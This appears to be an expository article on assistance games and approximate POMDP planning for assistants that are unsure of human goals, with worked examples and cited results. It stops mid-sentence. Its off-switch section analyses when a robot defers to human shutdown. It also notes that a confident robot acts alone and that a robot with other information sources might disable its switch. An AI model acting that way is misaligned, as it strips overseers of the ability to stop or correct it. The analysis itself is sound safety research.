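# Scalable approximations for acting under uncertainty about human goals

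## What the assistance problem is and why it is hard to solve exactly

An assistance problem arises when a machine works on a person's behalf without knowing exactly what that person wants. A kitchen robot may not know which dish the cook has in mind, and a desktop program may not know which folder the user is looking for. The machine can watch, guess, ask or hold off, and each option takes time or risks a mistake. Decision theory specifies exactly which to choose and when, but the exact answer takes far too long to compute for all but small problems. Working assistants therefore rely on approximations, which differ in how much of the exact answer's behaviour they preserve.

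Most of this work builds on two formal models. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) treats the person as part of the assistant's environment, with a hidden goal that they pursue in a way the assistant can predict. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the person as a second player who makes their own choices. Researchers now call both models "assistance games".

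### The assistance game

The starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of acting over time. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. An assistance game adds a second actor and a hidden parameter. In the definition that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give, it consists of:

- a set of world states $S$, which both players see;
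- a set of actions $A^H$ for the human and another, $A^R$, for the robot;
- a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters, of which the human alone observes the true one, $\theta$;
- a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ that both players share;
- a starting distribution $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, known to both, and a discount factor $\gamma$ for later rewards.

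The parameter $\theta$ stands for whatever the person wants, such as a dish, a folder, or a trade-off between speed and care. Because the robot's payoff is the person's actual reward, the robot has a reason to learn $\theta$ and the person has a reason to teach it. The designer does not need to add learning or teaching as a separate objective.

A small example from the same paper shows how this teaching works. A person needs paperclips and staples; a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to them and a staple $1-\theta$. In the first round the person makes two items. In the second the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose the robot starts out considering every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely, and the true value is 0.52. A person who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes that paperclips matter more and makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person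 makes one of each instead, they give up 0.04 in the first round, but a robot that infers they value the two about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total rises from 47.84 to 51. Given these responses from the robot, making one of each is the better choice for any $\theta$ between about 0.45 and 0.55.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that finding the best pair of strategies is easier in assistance games than in general problems with two cooperating actors and private information. Those general problems are NEXP-complete, a class even harder than the one described below. In an assistance game only $\theta$ is private, so one can rewrite the game as a problem for a single imaginary coordinator, whose hidden state is the world state together with $\theta$. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement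 Learning* that this makes the set of actions much larger, exponential in the number of reward parameters.

### The assistant's side: an assistance POMDP

Most practical systems simplify further by fixing a model of the person's behaviour in advance. This human model, $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$, gives the probability of each human action in each state under each goal. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) credits *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Rohin Shah et al., 2020) with showing that the assistant's best response to a fixed human is the solution of a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the whole state. In this assistance POMDP, the goal is hidden and the person's actions are evidence about it.

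Fern and colleagues allow the human model to be any rule that selects actions based on the current state and goal, even a poor one. A common choice is a "noisily rational" person, who usually picks good actions and makes small mistakes more often than serious ones.

The assistant keeps a belief $b(\theta)$, a probability for each possible goal. After seeing the person do $a^H$ in state $s$, it applies Bayes' rule:

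$$b'(\theta) = \frac{\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta')\, b(\theta')}$$

Suppose coffee and tea are equally likely, and the person reaches for the top shelf with probability 0.8 when they want coffee and 0.3 when they want tea. After one reach for the top shelf, the probability that they want coffee rises from 0.5 to 0.4/0.55, or about 0.73. If the world also changes differently under different goals, those changes enter the formula as further evidence. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) explain in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that once the agent has computed its belief properly, no further detail of the past would improve its decisions.

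The update depends on $\pi_H$. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that in an assistance game the belief changes according to the person's entire policy as well as the action they took. In the office-supplies example, making one paperclip and one staple signals near-indifference only because of what the person would have made at other values of $\theta$. An assistant with the wrong human model can therefore draw the wrong conclusion even if it observes the action correctly.

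With beliefs in place, the best course of action satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation in terms of the values of the situations that may follow it. With $t$ steps left,

$$V_t(s,b) = \max_{a} \Big[ \sum_\theta b(\theta) R(s,a;\theta) + \gamma \sum_{o} P(o \mid s,b,a)\, V_{t-1}(s_o, b_o) \Big]$$

Here $a$ is the assistant's action, $R$ is the reward averaged over the person's possible responses, and $o$ is what the assistant then observes, which consists of the new state and the person's action. The pair $(s_o, b_o)$ is the resulting state and updated belief. The first term is the expected immediate reward. The second accounts for future reward across every belief the assistant might come to hold and the actions it could then take.

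The value of information comes from that second term. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) restates a standard result that an agent that can never learn more about its reward function would behave exactly the same if it replaced its distribution over rewards with the average. So uncertainty about a goal changes behaviour only when the agent can expect to reduce it. The value of information is how much better the assistant expects to do by learning something before acting, minus any reward it gives up to learn it. If it gives up nothing, the value is never negative, since the assistant can always ignore what it learns.

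The equation contains no separate bonus for gathering information. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the POMDP approach does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because in general every action does both. For example, stopping to ask a question delays a robot, and driving down a corridor may reveal a dead end.

### Four behaviours of an exact solution

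Exact solutions of assistance problems tend to show four kinds of behaviour, and they are a convenient test of any approximation.

The assistant infers the goal from what the person does. On the podcast TalkRL, Shah illustrated the 2020 paper with a robot that is clearing dirty dishes when it sees someone gathering ingredients for a pie. The robot fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. It learns and helps within the same episode, whereas a system with a separate learning phase would watch one whole baking session and help at the next.

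It also hedges by choosing actions that do reasonably well under several goals. In the office-supplies game, a robot that has learned nothing expects $\theta$ to be 0.5 on average. Ninety paperclips then have an expected value of 45 and fifty of each have an expected value of 50, so the robot makes fifty of each, even though another batch would be better for most values of $\theta$. Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, contrast this kind of help with serving only the most likely goal.

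An assistant can also wait for evidence that will arrive whatever it does, such as which ingredient a cook reaches for. If an early mistake would be hard to undo, waiting may be the best choice.

The last behaviour is giving something up to gain information, and the usual example is asking a question. An agent that solves the problem exactly asks only when the answer could change its plans enough to outweigh the drawbacks of asking. Shah's example is a household robot that asks when its owner likes dinner, then what colour they would paint the house, then where they would hide if Martians landed. All three answers would tell the robot something about its owner's preferences, but only the first is likely to affect what it does soon.

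Another of Shah's examples combines these behaviours. Alice is at the office and wants a pie, but the robot does not know whether she would like apple, blueberry or cherry. All three need the same crust, so the robot makes the crust, waits for her to come home, asks about the filling and finishes the pie. Shah contrasts this with a design in which one module learns the reward and passes its estimate to a second module that acts. The second module neither asks questions nor leaves room in its plan for answers. A more accurate estimate would not fix this, because the problem comes from separating learning from planning.

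### The drinks problem

A problem small enough to solve by hand makes a useful benchmark. An assistant must serve tea or coffee, and the user is equally likely to want either. There are three steps. At each one the assistant may:

- serve a drink, which earns +10 if it is the right one and -10 if it is wrong, and ends the episode;
- ask, which costs 1 and gets a true answer;
- wait, which costs 0.1.

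The user reveals nothing unless the assistant asks, and later rewards count in full.

Solving the Bellman equation starts at the last step and works backwards. With one step left and even odds, serving is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. Waiting is worth −0.1, and asking is worth −1 because no time remains to use the answer. With two steps left, asking gives −1 and leads to a certain +10, for a total of 9. The table gives the value of each action at even odds, assuming the assistant acts optimally afterwards.

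| Steps left | Serve now | Wait | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 8.9 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | -0.1 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | -0.1 | -1 |

The optimal plan is to ask immediately and then serve what the user names, which is worth 9 in total. Since serving without asking is worth 0, the answer is worth 10, or 9 after subtracting the penalty of 1 for asking. Waiting first is worth almost as much, 8.9, but only because the assistant would still ask on the next step.

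The same arithmetic shows when the assistant should stop asking. If the likelier drink has probability $m$, serving it immediately is worth $20m - 10$ points, while asking is worth 9 whatever $m$ is. So if there is time to ask, the assistant should do so when $m$ is below 0.95 and serve immediately when it is above. Compared with asking, serving immediately loses 9 points when $m$ is 0.5 but only 0.2 when $m$ is 0.94.

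Waiting becomes worthwhile if we change one rule so that, after any wait, the user walks to the tea caddy or the coffee jar and so reveals which drink they want. Waiting one step and then serving is now worth 9.9, compared with 9 for asking. If the user sometimes walks to the wrong one, waiting is still better than asking as long as they walk to the right one more than 95.5 percent of the time. The exact solution compares information from watching the user and information from asking on the same scale.

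The drinks problem is closely related to the tiger problem, a standard teaching example for POMDPs. In the tiger problem, an agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one of them, and it can listen before opening either.

### The off-switch game

The value of information also explains a result that drew people worried about AI safety to assistance games. A machine pursuing almost any fixed objective has a reason to resist being switched off, since it cannot achieve the objective afterwards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that is unsure of the objective and a person who knows it better and can switch the robot off. The robot moves first. It can take an action without consulting the person, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

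Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which value is correct. Acting straight away has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Deferring is best because the person's decision depends on information that the robot lacks.

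The paper writes the incentive to defer, $\Delta$, as the value of deferring minus the better of the other two options. For a person who always decides correctly,

$$\Delta = \min\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\}$$

where $U$ is the action's true worth. The first quantity is what deferring gains over switching off, and the second what it gains over acting. With the numbers above, $\Delta$ is the smaller of 6 and 8, so 6. It is above zero whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. But it shrinks as the robot grows confident. If the action is good with probability 0.9, acting alone is worth 7 and deferring 9, and the incentive falls to 2. A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring.

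The argument for deferring holds only up to a point when the person makes mistakes. The paper models a noisily rational person who allows the action with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means more errors. With $\beta = 10$, this person allows the good action about 73 percent of the time and the bad one about 12 percent. In the first example, deferring is still worth 3.4, well above 0. In the second, where the robot is 90 percent sure, deferring to the same person is worth about 6.3 and acting alone is worth 7, so the robot acts alone. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

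For a robot whose belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they derive a general formula:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU}\right] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

The derivative measures how strongly the person's permission tracks the action's real worth, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer the more uncertain it is and the better the person can tell good actions from bad ones, but less reason the more often the person overrules it. If the person presses the switch at random, the derivative is zero and deferring is never strictly better than the best alternative.

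The result is therefore conditional, and making the robot as unsure as possible is not enough to satisfy the condition. In the paper's simulations, the robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports. More uncertainty strengthens the incentive to defer but makes the robot less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it must choose among. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also finds that deference requires uncertainty about the person's utility, and it studies how the best strategy changes when sending messages reduces the payoff. In the first example above, if consulting the person reduced the payoff by 7, the robot would switch itself off instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that their model gives the robot only one source of information. If it had another, it might disable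 the switch, learn what it needs there, and decide alone.

### Why exact solutions are out of reach

The drinks problem took a few lines of arithmetic. The method does not scale, for reasons that compound one another.

Beliefs are continuous, so they cannot all be listed in a table. Even with two drinks, the probability of tea can be any number from 0 to 1. Exact solvers use the shape of the value function, which the lecture notes *POMDP Example* describe as piecewise linear and convex. In the drinks problem with two steps left, if $p$ is the probability of tea, the value is the largest of $10-20p$ (serving coffee), 9 (asking) and $20p-10$ (serving tea), each of which is a straight line in $p$. With twenty goals the lines become flat surfaces in nineteen dimensions, and their number can grow extremely fast with each further step. Laidlaw and colleagues work with a building game that has more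 than $10^{400}$ possible goals, so the assistant could not even list the probability of each one.

Plans also branch, because a plan must specify an action for every observation the assistant might make. Suppose the assistant has four actions (serve tea, serve coffee, wait, ask) and the person has three possible responses ("tea", "coffee", silence). If any response could follow any action, a three-step plan would have 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 decision points, so there would be $4^{13}$ such plans, or about 67 million. With four steps, there would be around $10^{24}$. Most of these plans are absurd and a good solver discards them early, but the number it has to consider still grows rapidly as steps are added.

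Better algorithms probably cannot remove the difficulty entirely. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning with partly observed states is PSPACE-complete. This places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and no limit on time, which are at least as hard as NP-complete problems. They also showed that even an assistant with unlimited time to compute in advance most likely could not, in general, act optimally using only quick calculations on the spot.

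Assistance problems are no easier than POMDPs in general, even though only the goal is hidden and it stays fixed during an episode. Fern and colleagues proved that their assistance problems are PSPACE-complete even when every action has a fully predictable effect on the world, a restriction that makes ordinary POMDPs NP-complete. The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. In the puzzle, two sides take turns setting the variables of a formula made of many clauses to true or false, and the question is whether the second side can always make every clause true. In the assistance version, the person secretly picks one clause as their goal and sets their own variables by coin flips. The assistant sets the rest and earns 1 if the secret clause comes out true. Its expected reward is 1 only if it can satisfy every clause however the coins land, which is the same as solving the original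 puzzle. A fast, exact assistant would therefore solve every such puzzle fast.

This theorem is about the worst case, in which the person's actions reveal nothing about the goal until it is too late for the assistant to use the information. Fern and colleagues call such problems pathological compared with realistic ones. Real users reveal information about their goals all the time. The theorem rules out an efficient method that solves every assistance problem exactly, but it leaves open how well a fast method does in a kitchen or a file browser. Under tighter restrictions on the person and the assistant, even a greedy assistant has bounded losses.

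Approximate solutions have no general guarantee either. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several kinds of POMDP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor or a constant amount of the best one, unless complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are equal.

A newer paper, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), studies the full two-player game over many short rounds. In each round the person sees a preference, which may differ from the last, and takes an action; the assistant sees the action and responds. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are $5^{15}$ pairs of strategies, about 30 billion. The paper gives efficient learning algorithms for both players whose average reward approaches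 at least $1-1/e$, or 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, another equality that few researchers expect. The hard part is finding a good code between the person's actions and the assistant's responses. Unlike in the drinks problem, there is no long plan to compute, because each round is a single exchange.

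### Bayes-adaptive problems

The assistance problem is a special case of the Bayes-adaptive problem, in which the agent does not know which task it faces and starts with a prior over the possible tasks. The classic small example is a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. Fern and colleagues describe their model of assistance as a collection of MDPs, one for each goal, and the assistant acts in one of them without knowing which. These MDPs share the same states and differ mainly in what the person wants and does. In the general Bayes-adaptive problem, the MDPs can differ in any respect, including how the world responds to actions.

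The Bellman equation above still applies, with a belief about tasks replacing the belief about goals. Its solution is the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximizes expected reward under the prior, accounting for what the agent will learn from its actions. In the drinks problem, that policy is to ask and then serve.

A gambler sees what each pull pays and can learn from it directly, but an assistant often sees no reward during the task and must learn from the person, by watching or asking. A method designed for unknown tasks can therefore serve as an assistant only if it observes what the person does and its training or model links those actions to what the person wants.

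## A cooking game: planning over what the robot believes

Malik and colleagues tested the limits of exact planning in a small cooking game. A person and a robot have bread, meat and tomatoes. The person wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes) but cannot tell the robot which. At each step, each of them prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. Both score 1 if they make the dish the person wanted, and 0 otherwise.

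If the person ignored the robot while cooking, this would be an assistance POMDP with a fixed human model. But, as with the paperclips and staples, a person who knows the robot is learning may choose differently to teach it, so each player's best choice depends on the other's. Malik and colleagues solved for both players' strategies together.

### From two players to one planner

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the two players with an imaginary coordinator that sees the state of the kitchen but not the recipe. The coordinator therefore gives the person a rule that covers every recipe, such as "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup", rather than a single action. The person applies the rule to the recipe they have in mind. The robot has no private information, so the coordinator gives it an action.

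Each choice the coordinator makes is therefore a pair, a rule for the person and an action for the robot. A rule assigns one of $|A^H|$ actions to each of $|\Theta|$ recipes, which gives $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ possible rules and

$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \times |A^R|$$

pairs. With three ingredients and the option of doing nothing, each player has four actions. Two recipes then give 4² × 4 = 64 pairs, and six recipes give 16,384. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had warned that this larger action space could leave the problem very hard to solve.

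### Working out the person's reply

Malik and colleagues removed the rules from the search. The person knows the recipe and can therefore work out the best reply to any plan the robot might follow, so the planner can calculate that reply on the person's behalf.

A plan for the robot, $\sigma = (a^R, v)$, consists of an action now and a follow-up plan $v(a^H)$ for each thing the person might do. Let $\alpha_\sigma(s)$ be the value of the plan when the true situation is $s$, which includes the recipe. Because the planner works backwards from the last step, it already knows the value of every follow-up plan. For a person in situation $s$, the future value of replying with $a^H$ is

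$$Q_H(s, a^H, \sigma) = \sum_{s'} \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')\, T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$$

where $T$ gives the probability of each next situation. A rational person picks the reply with the highest value, so the update becomes

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} Q_H(s, a^H, \sigma)$$

The resulting plan is as good as one found by searching over rules, because once the robot's plan is fixed, the best reply for someone who wants soup does not depend on what someone who wants a sandwich would do. The planner can therefore find each reply separately. With six recipes and four actions, it compares 6 × 4 = 24 replies for each robot plan, whereas the coordinator had 4⁶ = 4,096 rules. The number of actions in the planning problem falls to $|A^R|$.

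The same change also works when people make mistakes. Instead of taking the maximum, the planner averages over the person's replies, weighting each by its probability under a human model that depends on $Q_H$. The noisily rational person from the previous section fits this form.

The main timing experiment used two ingredients, so each player had three actions. The table shows the time to find an optimal robot policy.

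| Recipes | Coordinator's choices | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.071 s |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 s | 0.111 s |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.158 s |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.219 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.307 s |

These timings are from 2018, on a machine with 16 GB of memory, and how quickly they grow matters more than their exact values. The modified update still has to search over the robot's plans, and the number of plans grows quickly as the person gets more possible actions. Adding a third ingredient raised the modified update's time to five seconds, while the standard method had not finished after two hours.

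### Waiting to mean "sandwich"

The solutions contained a signal that nobody had programmed. Malik and colleagues compared two kinds of person in the two-recipe game. One kind cooks as if the robot had nothing to learn. This person starts soup with any of the three ingredients at random, and starts a sandwich with meat or bread. If they prepare bread first, the probability that they want soup falls only from 0.5 to 0.4, because bread is a reasonable start to either dish.

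The other kind of person takes the robot's learning into account. They prepare tomatoes if they want soup, and do nothing if they want a sandwich. Doing nothing gives up a chance to cook, but it lets the robot infer that they don't want soup, since they would otherwise have prepared tomatoes.

In games with three ingredients, these jointly planned pairs made the right dish every time. When the person did not teach, the robot's best response still failed up to half the time, depending on the number of recipes, because better planning could not replace the evidence the person had not given.

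Malik and colleagues also tested robots with people who did not always behave as the robot expected, using four recipes. When the person taught, the pair succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on average, even if the person made mistakes. When the person did not teach, success fell to about 70 percent if they chose rationally and about 40 percent if they made mistakes. Most of the benefit came from the person's teaching, and even a robot trained for a rational person who does not teach made the right dish every time with a rational person who did.

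It is less clear whether real people teach like this. In a pilot with 12 participants, the robot that expected teaching did significantly better only with five recipes, the hardest setting. Ten of the 12 preferred it, but the experimenters had told them which robot was the "student" and which was the "observer". *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* later simplified this kind of teaching by assuming that the robot will know the goal after the current step.

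### Planning at selected beliefs

Even with the modified update, exact planning has to find the best plan for every possible belief. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, point out that updating a belief is much easier than planning with one. Robots could already track beliefs over a million states in real time, while exact planning seemed infeasible beyond a few dozen. Their method, point-based value iteration, plans only for a selected set of beliefs:

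1. Start with the initial belief and a few trivial plans.
2. At each belief in the set, build a one-step-longer plan for each action, using the best stored plan after each possible observation. Store only the best result.
3. From each belief, simulate every action once to see what beliefs it could lead to. Add the one furthest from those already in the set.
4. Repeat until time runs out.

The number of stored plans can never exceed the number of selected beliefs, so it no longer explodes with the length of the plan. For their version of the method, Malik and colleagues proved that the error is at most

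$$\frac{(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\epsilon_B}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_B$ is the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest selected one.

The drinks problem shows why the selection matters. Suppose the set contains only even odds. With one step left, serving tea and serving coffee tie at 0, so the planner stores just one of them, say serving tea. With two steps left, it calculates the value of asking using only that stored plan, which earns 10 if the user answers "tea" but still serves tea and loses 10 if the user answers "coffee". Asking appears to be worth −1, so the planner guesses which drink to serve.

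If the set also includes certainty of tea and certainty of coffee, the planner stores both ways of serving, and the value of asking rises to the correct 9. The third step of the algorithm tends to find these beliefs because asking moves the belief further than any other action. In general, a point-based planner can value a question correctly only if it has good plans for the beliefs that the answers would produce.

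Malik and colleagues gave the standard and modified versions an hour each in the cooking game. With five ingredients, the standard version scored 0. The modified version reached the maximum score of 0.9025 with five, six and seven ingredients. With four recipes, the standard version scored 0.451 and the modified version scored 0.679.

### One search tree for every goal

Monte Carlo tree search avoids choosing beliefs in advance. It starts from the current situation and uses simulations to decide which futures to examine. Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, adapted it to hidden states in an algorithm called POMCP. Each simulation in an assistance problem goes as follows:

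1. Draw one goal from the current belief and keep it for the whole simulation.
2. At each point $h$ in the tree, choose the action $a$ with the highest value of $V(ha) + c\sqrt{\log N(h)/N(ha)}$. Here $V$ is the average score so far, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ controls how often the search retries actions that look poor.
3. Use a simulator to generate what the person does under the sampled goal, and follow the matching branch.
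4. On leaving the tree, add one new node and finish with a simple policy, such as random actions.
5. Add the resulting score to the averages along the path.

When time runs out, the assistant takes the action with the highest average, observes what happens, and keeps only the matching part of the tree. The hidden states that reached that part during simulation become its new belief. The algorithm needs only a simulator, not a table of probabilities. Silver and Veness used it on a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{56}$ states.

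Each node in the tree represents a history of the actions and observations so far. Simulations with different goals pass through the same node if they have the same history, and their results go into the same averages. The sampled goal determines the simulated person's behavior and the simulation's score, but it cannot determine which action the assistant chooses. The resulting plan therefore uses only what the assistant would know.

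In the drinks problem, about half the simulations have tea as the goal and half have coffee. Serving tea immediately earns 10 in one half and loses 10 in the other, so its average approaches 0. When a simulation begins with the question, the next node depends on the answer. Only simulations with tea as the goal reach the node after the answer "tea", so serving tea there always earns 10. As the search learns what to serve after each answer, the average for asking approaches 9. If the search instead planned separately for each goal, it would find that serving the right drink earns 10 and that asking first wastes a point.

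The search can overlook asking if it stops too soon. Suppose it has tried each action once. Each way of serving had a 50 percent chance of scoring +10, so there is a 75 percent chance that at least one did. A single trial of asking can score at most 9, and one of waiting at most 9.9, so the assistant would serve a drink on a guess three times out of four.

A shallow tree causes an error that is harder to fix. If the tree contains only the first action and every simulation continues at random, asking averages about −1.4, because the simulated assistant usually ignores the answer. Serving averages 0. More simulations only make the search favor serving more strongly. The tree needs one more layer so that the search can use the answer to choose the next action. Even a deeper search can fail if the constant $c$ is too small. A first trial that asks and then serves the wrong drink scores −11, lower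 than serving immediately can ever score, so the search may never try asking again.

Silver and Veness proved that the estimates converge to the optimal values as the number of simulations grows, provided the belief is correct and $c$ is suitable. Malik and colleagues added their modified update by keeping separate averages for the person's actions under each recipe, because the person knows the recipe. The robot's averages still pool all recipes. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 simulations, this version averaged 0.631, compared with 0.429 for standard POMCP. The reported spreads were large, about 0.2 either way. With six or seven ingredients, only this version, of the methods they tried, solved the game within 30,000 simulations.

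### Searching when the world is also unknown

The same idea works for Bayes-adaptive problems. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) introduced BAMCP, an algorithm for an agent that does not know how the world responds to its actions. Each simulation draws one complete set of rules for the world from the agent's belief and keeps it to the end, so the search never applies Bayes' rule inside the tree.

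The simulations that reach a node still contain each goal in the right proportion. In the earlier example, a person reaches for the top shelf with probability 0.8 if they want coffee and 0.3 if they want tea. Of 1,000 simulations, 500 start with each goal. About 400 of the coffee simulations and 150 of the tea ones reach the top-shelf node, so coffee accounts for 400/550, the same 73 percent that Bayes' rule gave. This works because the search chooses its actions without using the sampled model. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) relies on this condition in its proof.

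BAMCP also saves time by generating only the parts of the sampled world that a simulation visits. In a standard maze test it scored 965, while the next best method Guez and colleagues listed scored 818. BAMCP reaches the Bayes-optimal policy only in the limit of infinitely many simulations. As *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) notes, its belief covers how the world works but usually not the reward, which is what an assistant does not know.

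### Advising a person with unknown biases

De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, extended BAMCP to unknown rewards and unknown human biases. Their assistant makes suggestions of the form "have you considered doing this?" and leaves the decision to the person. In their human model, the person first picks an action $a$ of their own, usually a good one by their own lights. They then switch to the suggested action $a'$ with probability

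$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(Q(a') - Q(a))}}$$

where $Q$ is the value the person assigns to each action, which may be mistaken, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose the better one.

In one experiment, the person plans a day trip from 100 possible sights. About half the simulated people have an anchoring bias: they won't consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. A refusal could therefore reflect the bias or a dislike of the sight. Suppose a person has an even chance of liking museums and, independently, an even chance of having the bias. Suppose also that they accept a distant museum only if they like museums and lack the bias. If they refuse, the probability that they like museums is still one in three. An assistant that ignored the bias would put that probability at zero.

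Each simulation draws both a set of preferences and a set of biases. The search can therefore favour a suggestion because the person's response would be informative, as well as because the person might accept it. Over 75 simulated trips, the assistant did significantly better than every alternative from 18 interactions onwards. It also beat versions of itself that assumed everyone had the bias or that nobody did. In a second task, managing the stock of three products, people earned 185.5 on average with the assistant and 123.7 without help. A system that knew the true reward and took over completely earned 187.6.

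All these people were simulated, and they followed the same kind of choice model that the assistant used to interpret them. De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when the assistant's model of people is wrong. The search also required a lot of computation. For the day trip, it ran 750,000 simulations for each piece of advice and looked only two steps ahead, giving no value to anything later. That is enough to account for a response that improves the next suggestion, but not for information that becomes useful only further ahead.

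### Choosing actions to reveal a goal

Active goal recognition is the problem of working out what someone is trying to do when the observer's own actions affect what it sees. In *Uncertainty-Resilient Active Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants*, Saborío, Vinci and colleagues (2025) built a robot that brings parts to a worker assembling one of two types of insect hotel. The robot does not know which type, and its cameras may misread the parts. It loses 0.5 points each time it looks. It gains 2 for delivering a part under the right conditions but loses 10 if it delivers one with too little information.

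The robot tended to bring parts common to both types first and to hold back type-specific ones until it had seen more. It hedged, then gave up some reward to gather information, though nobody wrote a rule for either behaviour. The penalty of 10 strongly encourages this, however, since one uninformed delivery loses as much reward as twenty looks. Saborío and colleagues attribute the order of deliveries to their risk-averse rewards. The caution also took time. In 20 simulated runs of one scenario, the worker finished in 344 seconds on average and spent 227 of them waiting for parts. POMCP could solve the problem, but a planner that concentrated its search on relevant actions earned substantially more reward.

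Shallow search is a problem in practice too. In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025) studied an observer that moves around a grid, sees only nearby cells, and tries to identify which of three places another agent is heading for. They compared tree search, at 100 simulations per move, with a greedy rule that heads for the agent's most likely position. On the large grid, tree search identified the goal more often than the greedy rule when observer and agent started close together (86 percent of the time against 80), but less often when they started far apart (30 percent against 60). The search looked only about four steps ahead on large grids, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it often failed to reach a future in which the observer sees the agent.

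Researchers have tried both deeper and narrower searches. The solver in Kim and Kurniawati's *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (2025) samples long futures while changing the policy gradually. It outperformed other current planners on a helicopter problem that needs about 150 steps. For dialogue, *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) describes a tree search that penalizes every turn and looks up simulated answers in a table instead of calling a language model for each one.

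*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) again uses recipes. Its planner searches over alternating human and robot actions, and the search tree grows exponentially with the number of steps. When the tree becomes too large, the planner explores only actions that would help with the most likely goals. This keeps the search manageable but could cut out an action mainly useful for testing a less likely goal. The planner also scores usefulness across goals and reduction of uncertainty separately, so its designers must choose how to weight them.

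## A shared-control robot arm: assuming the goal will soon be known

Tree search is too slow for a robot arm that someone is steering with a joystick. The arm has to respond many times a second, and it can move in any direction at any speed, so there is no short list of actions to search. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) proposed scoring each movement as if the person's goal will become known immediately afterwards, which takes much less computation.

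In shared autonomy, a person and a robot control the same machine at the same time. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) tried the rule on a task that matters to people who rely on assistive arms. A plate holds three bites of food, and the user steers a fork until it is above the one they want. The fork can move along three axes and rotate about three, but the joystick controls only two of these six motions at a time, so the user has to keep pressing a button to switch between them.

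Most earlier systems used what Javdani and colleagues call predict-then-act. The robot first works out the user's goal with high confidence and then helps with that goal alone. On a crowded plate, the robot may not be confident until the fork has almost reached the food, and by then there is little left to help with.

### Averaging over goals

If the robot knew the goal, it would face an ordinary MDP. Let $Q_\theta(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally for goal $\theta$. Hindsight optimization, also called QMDP, averages these values using the robot's current belief:

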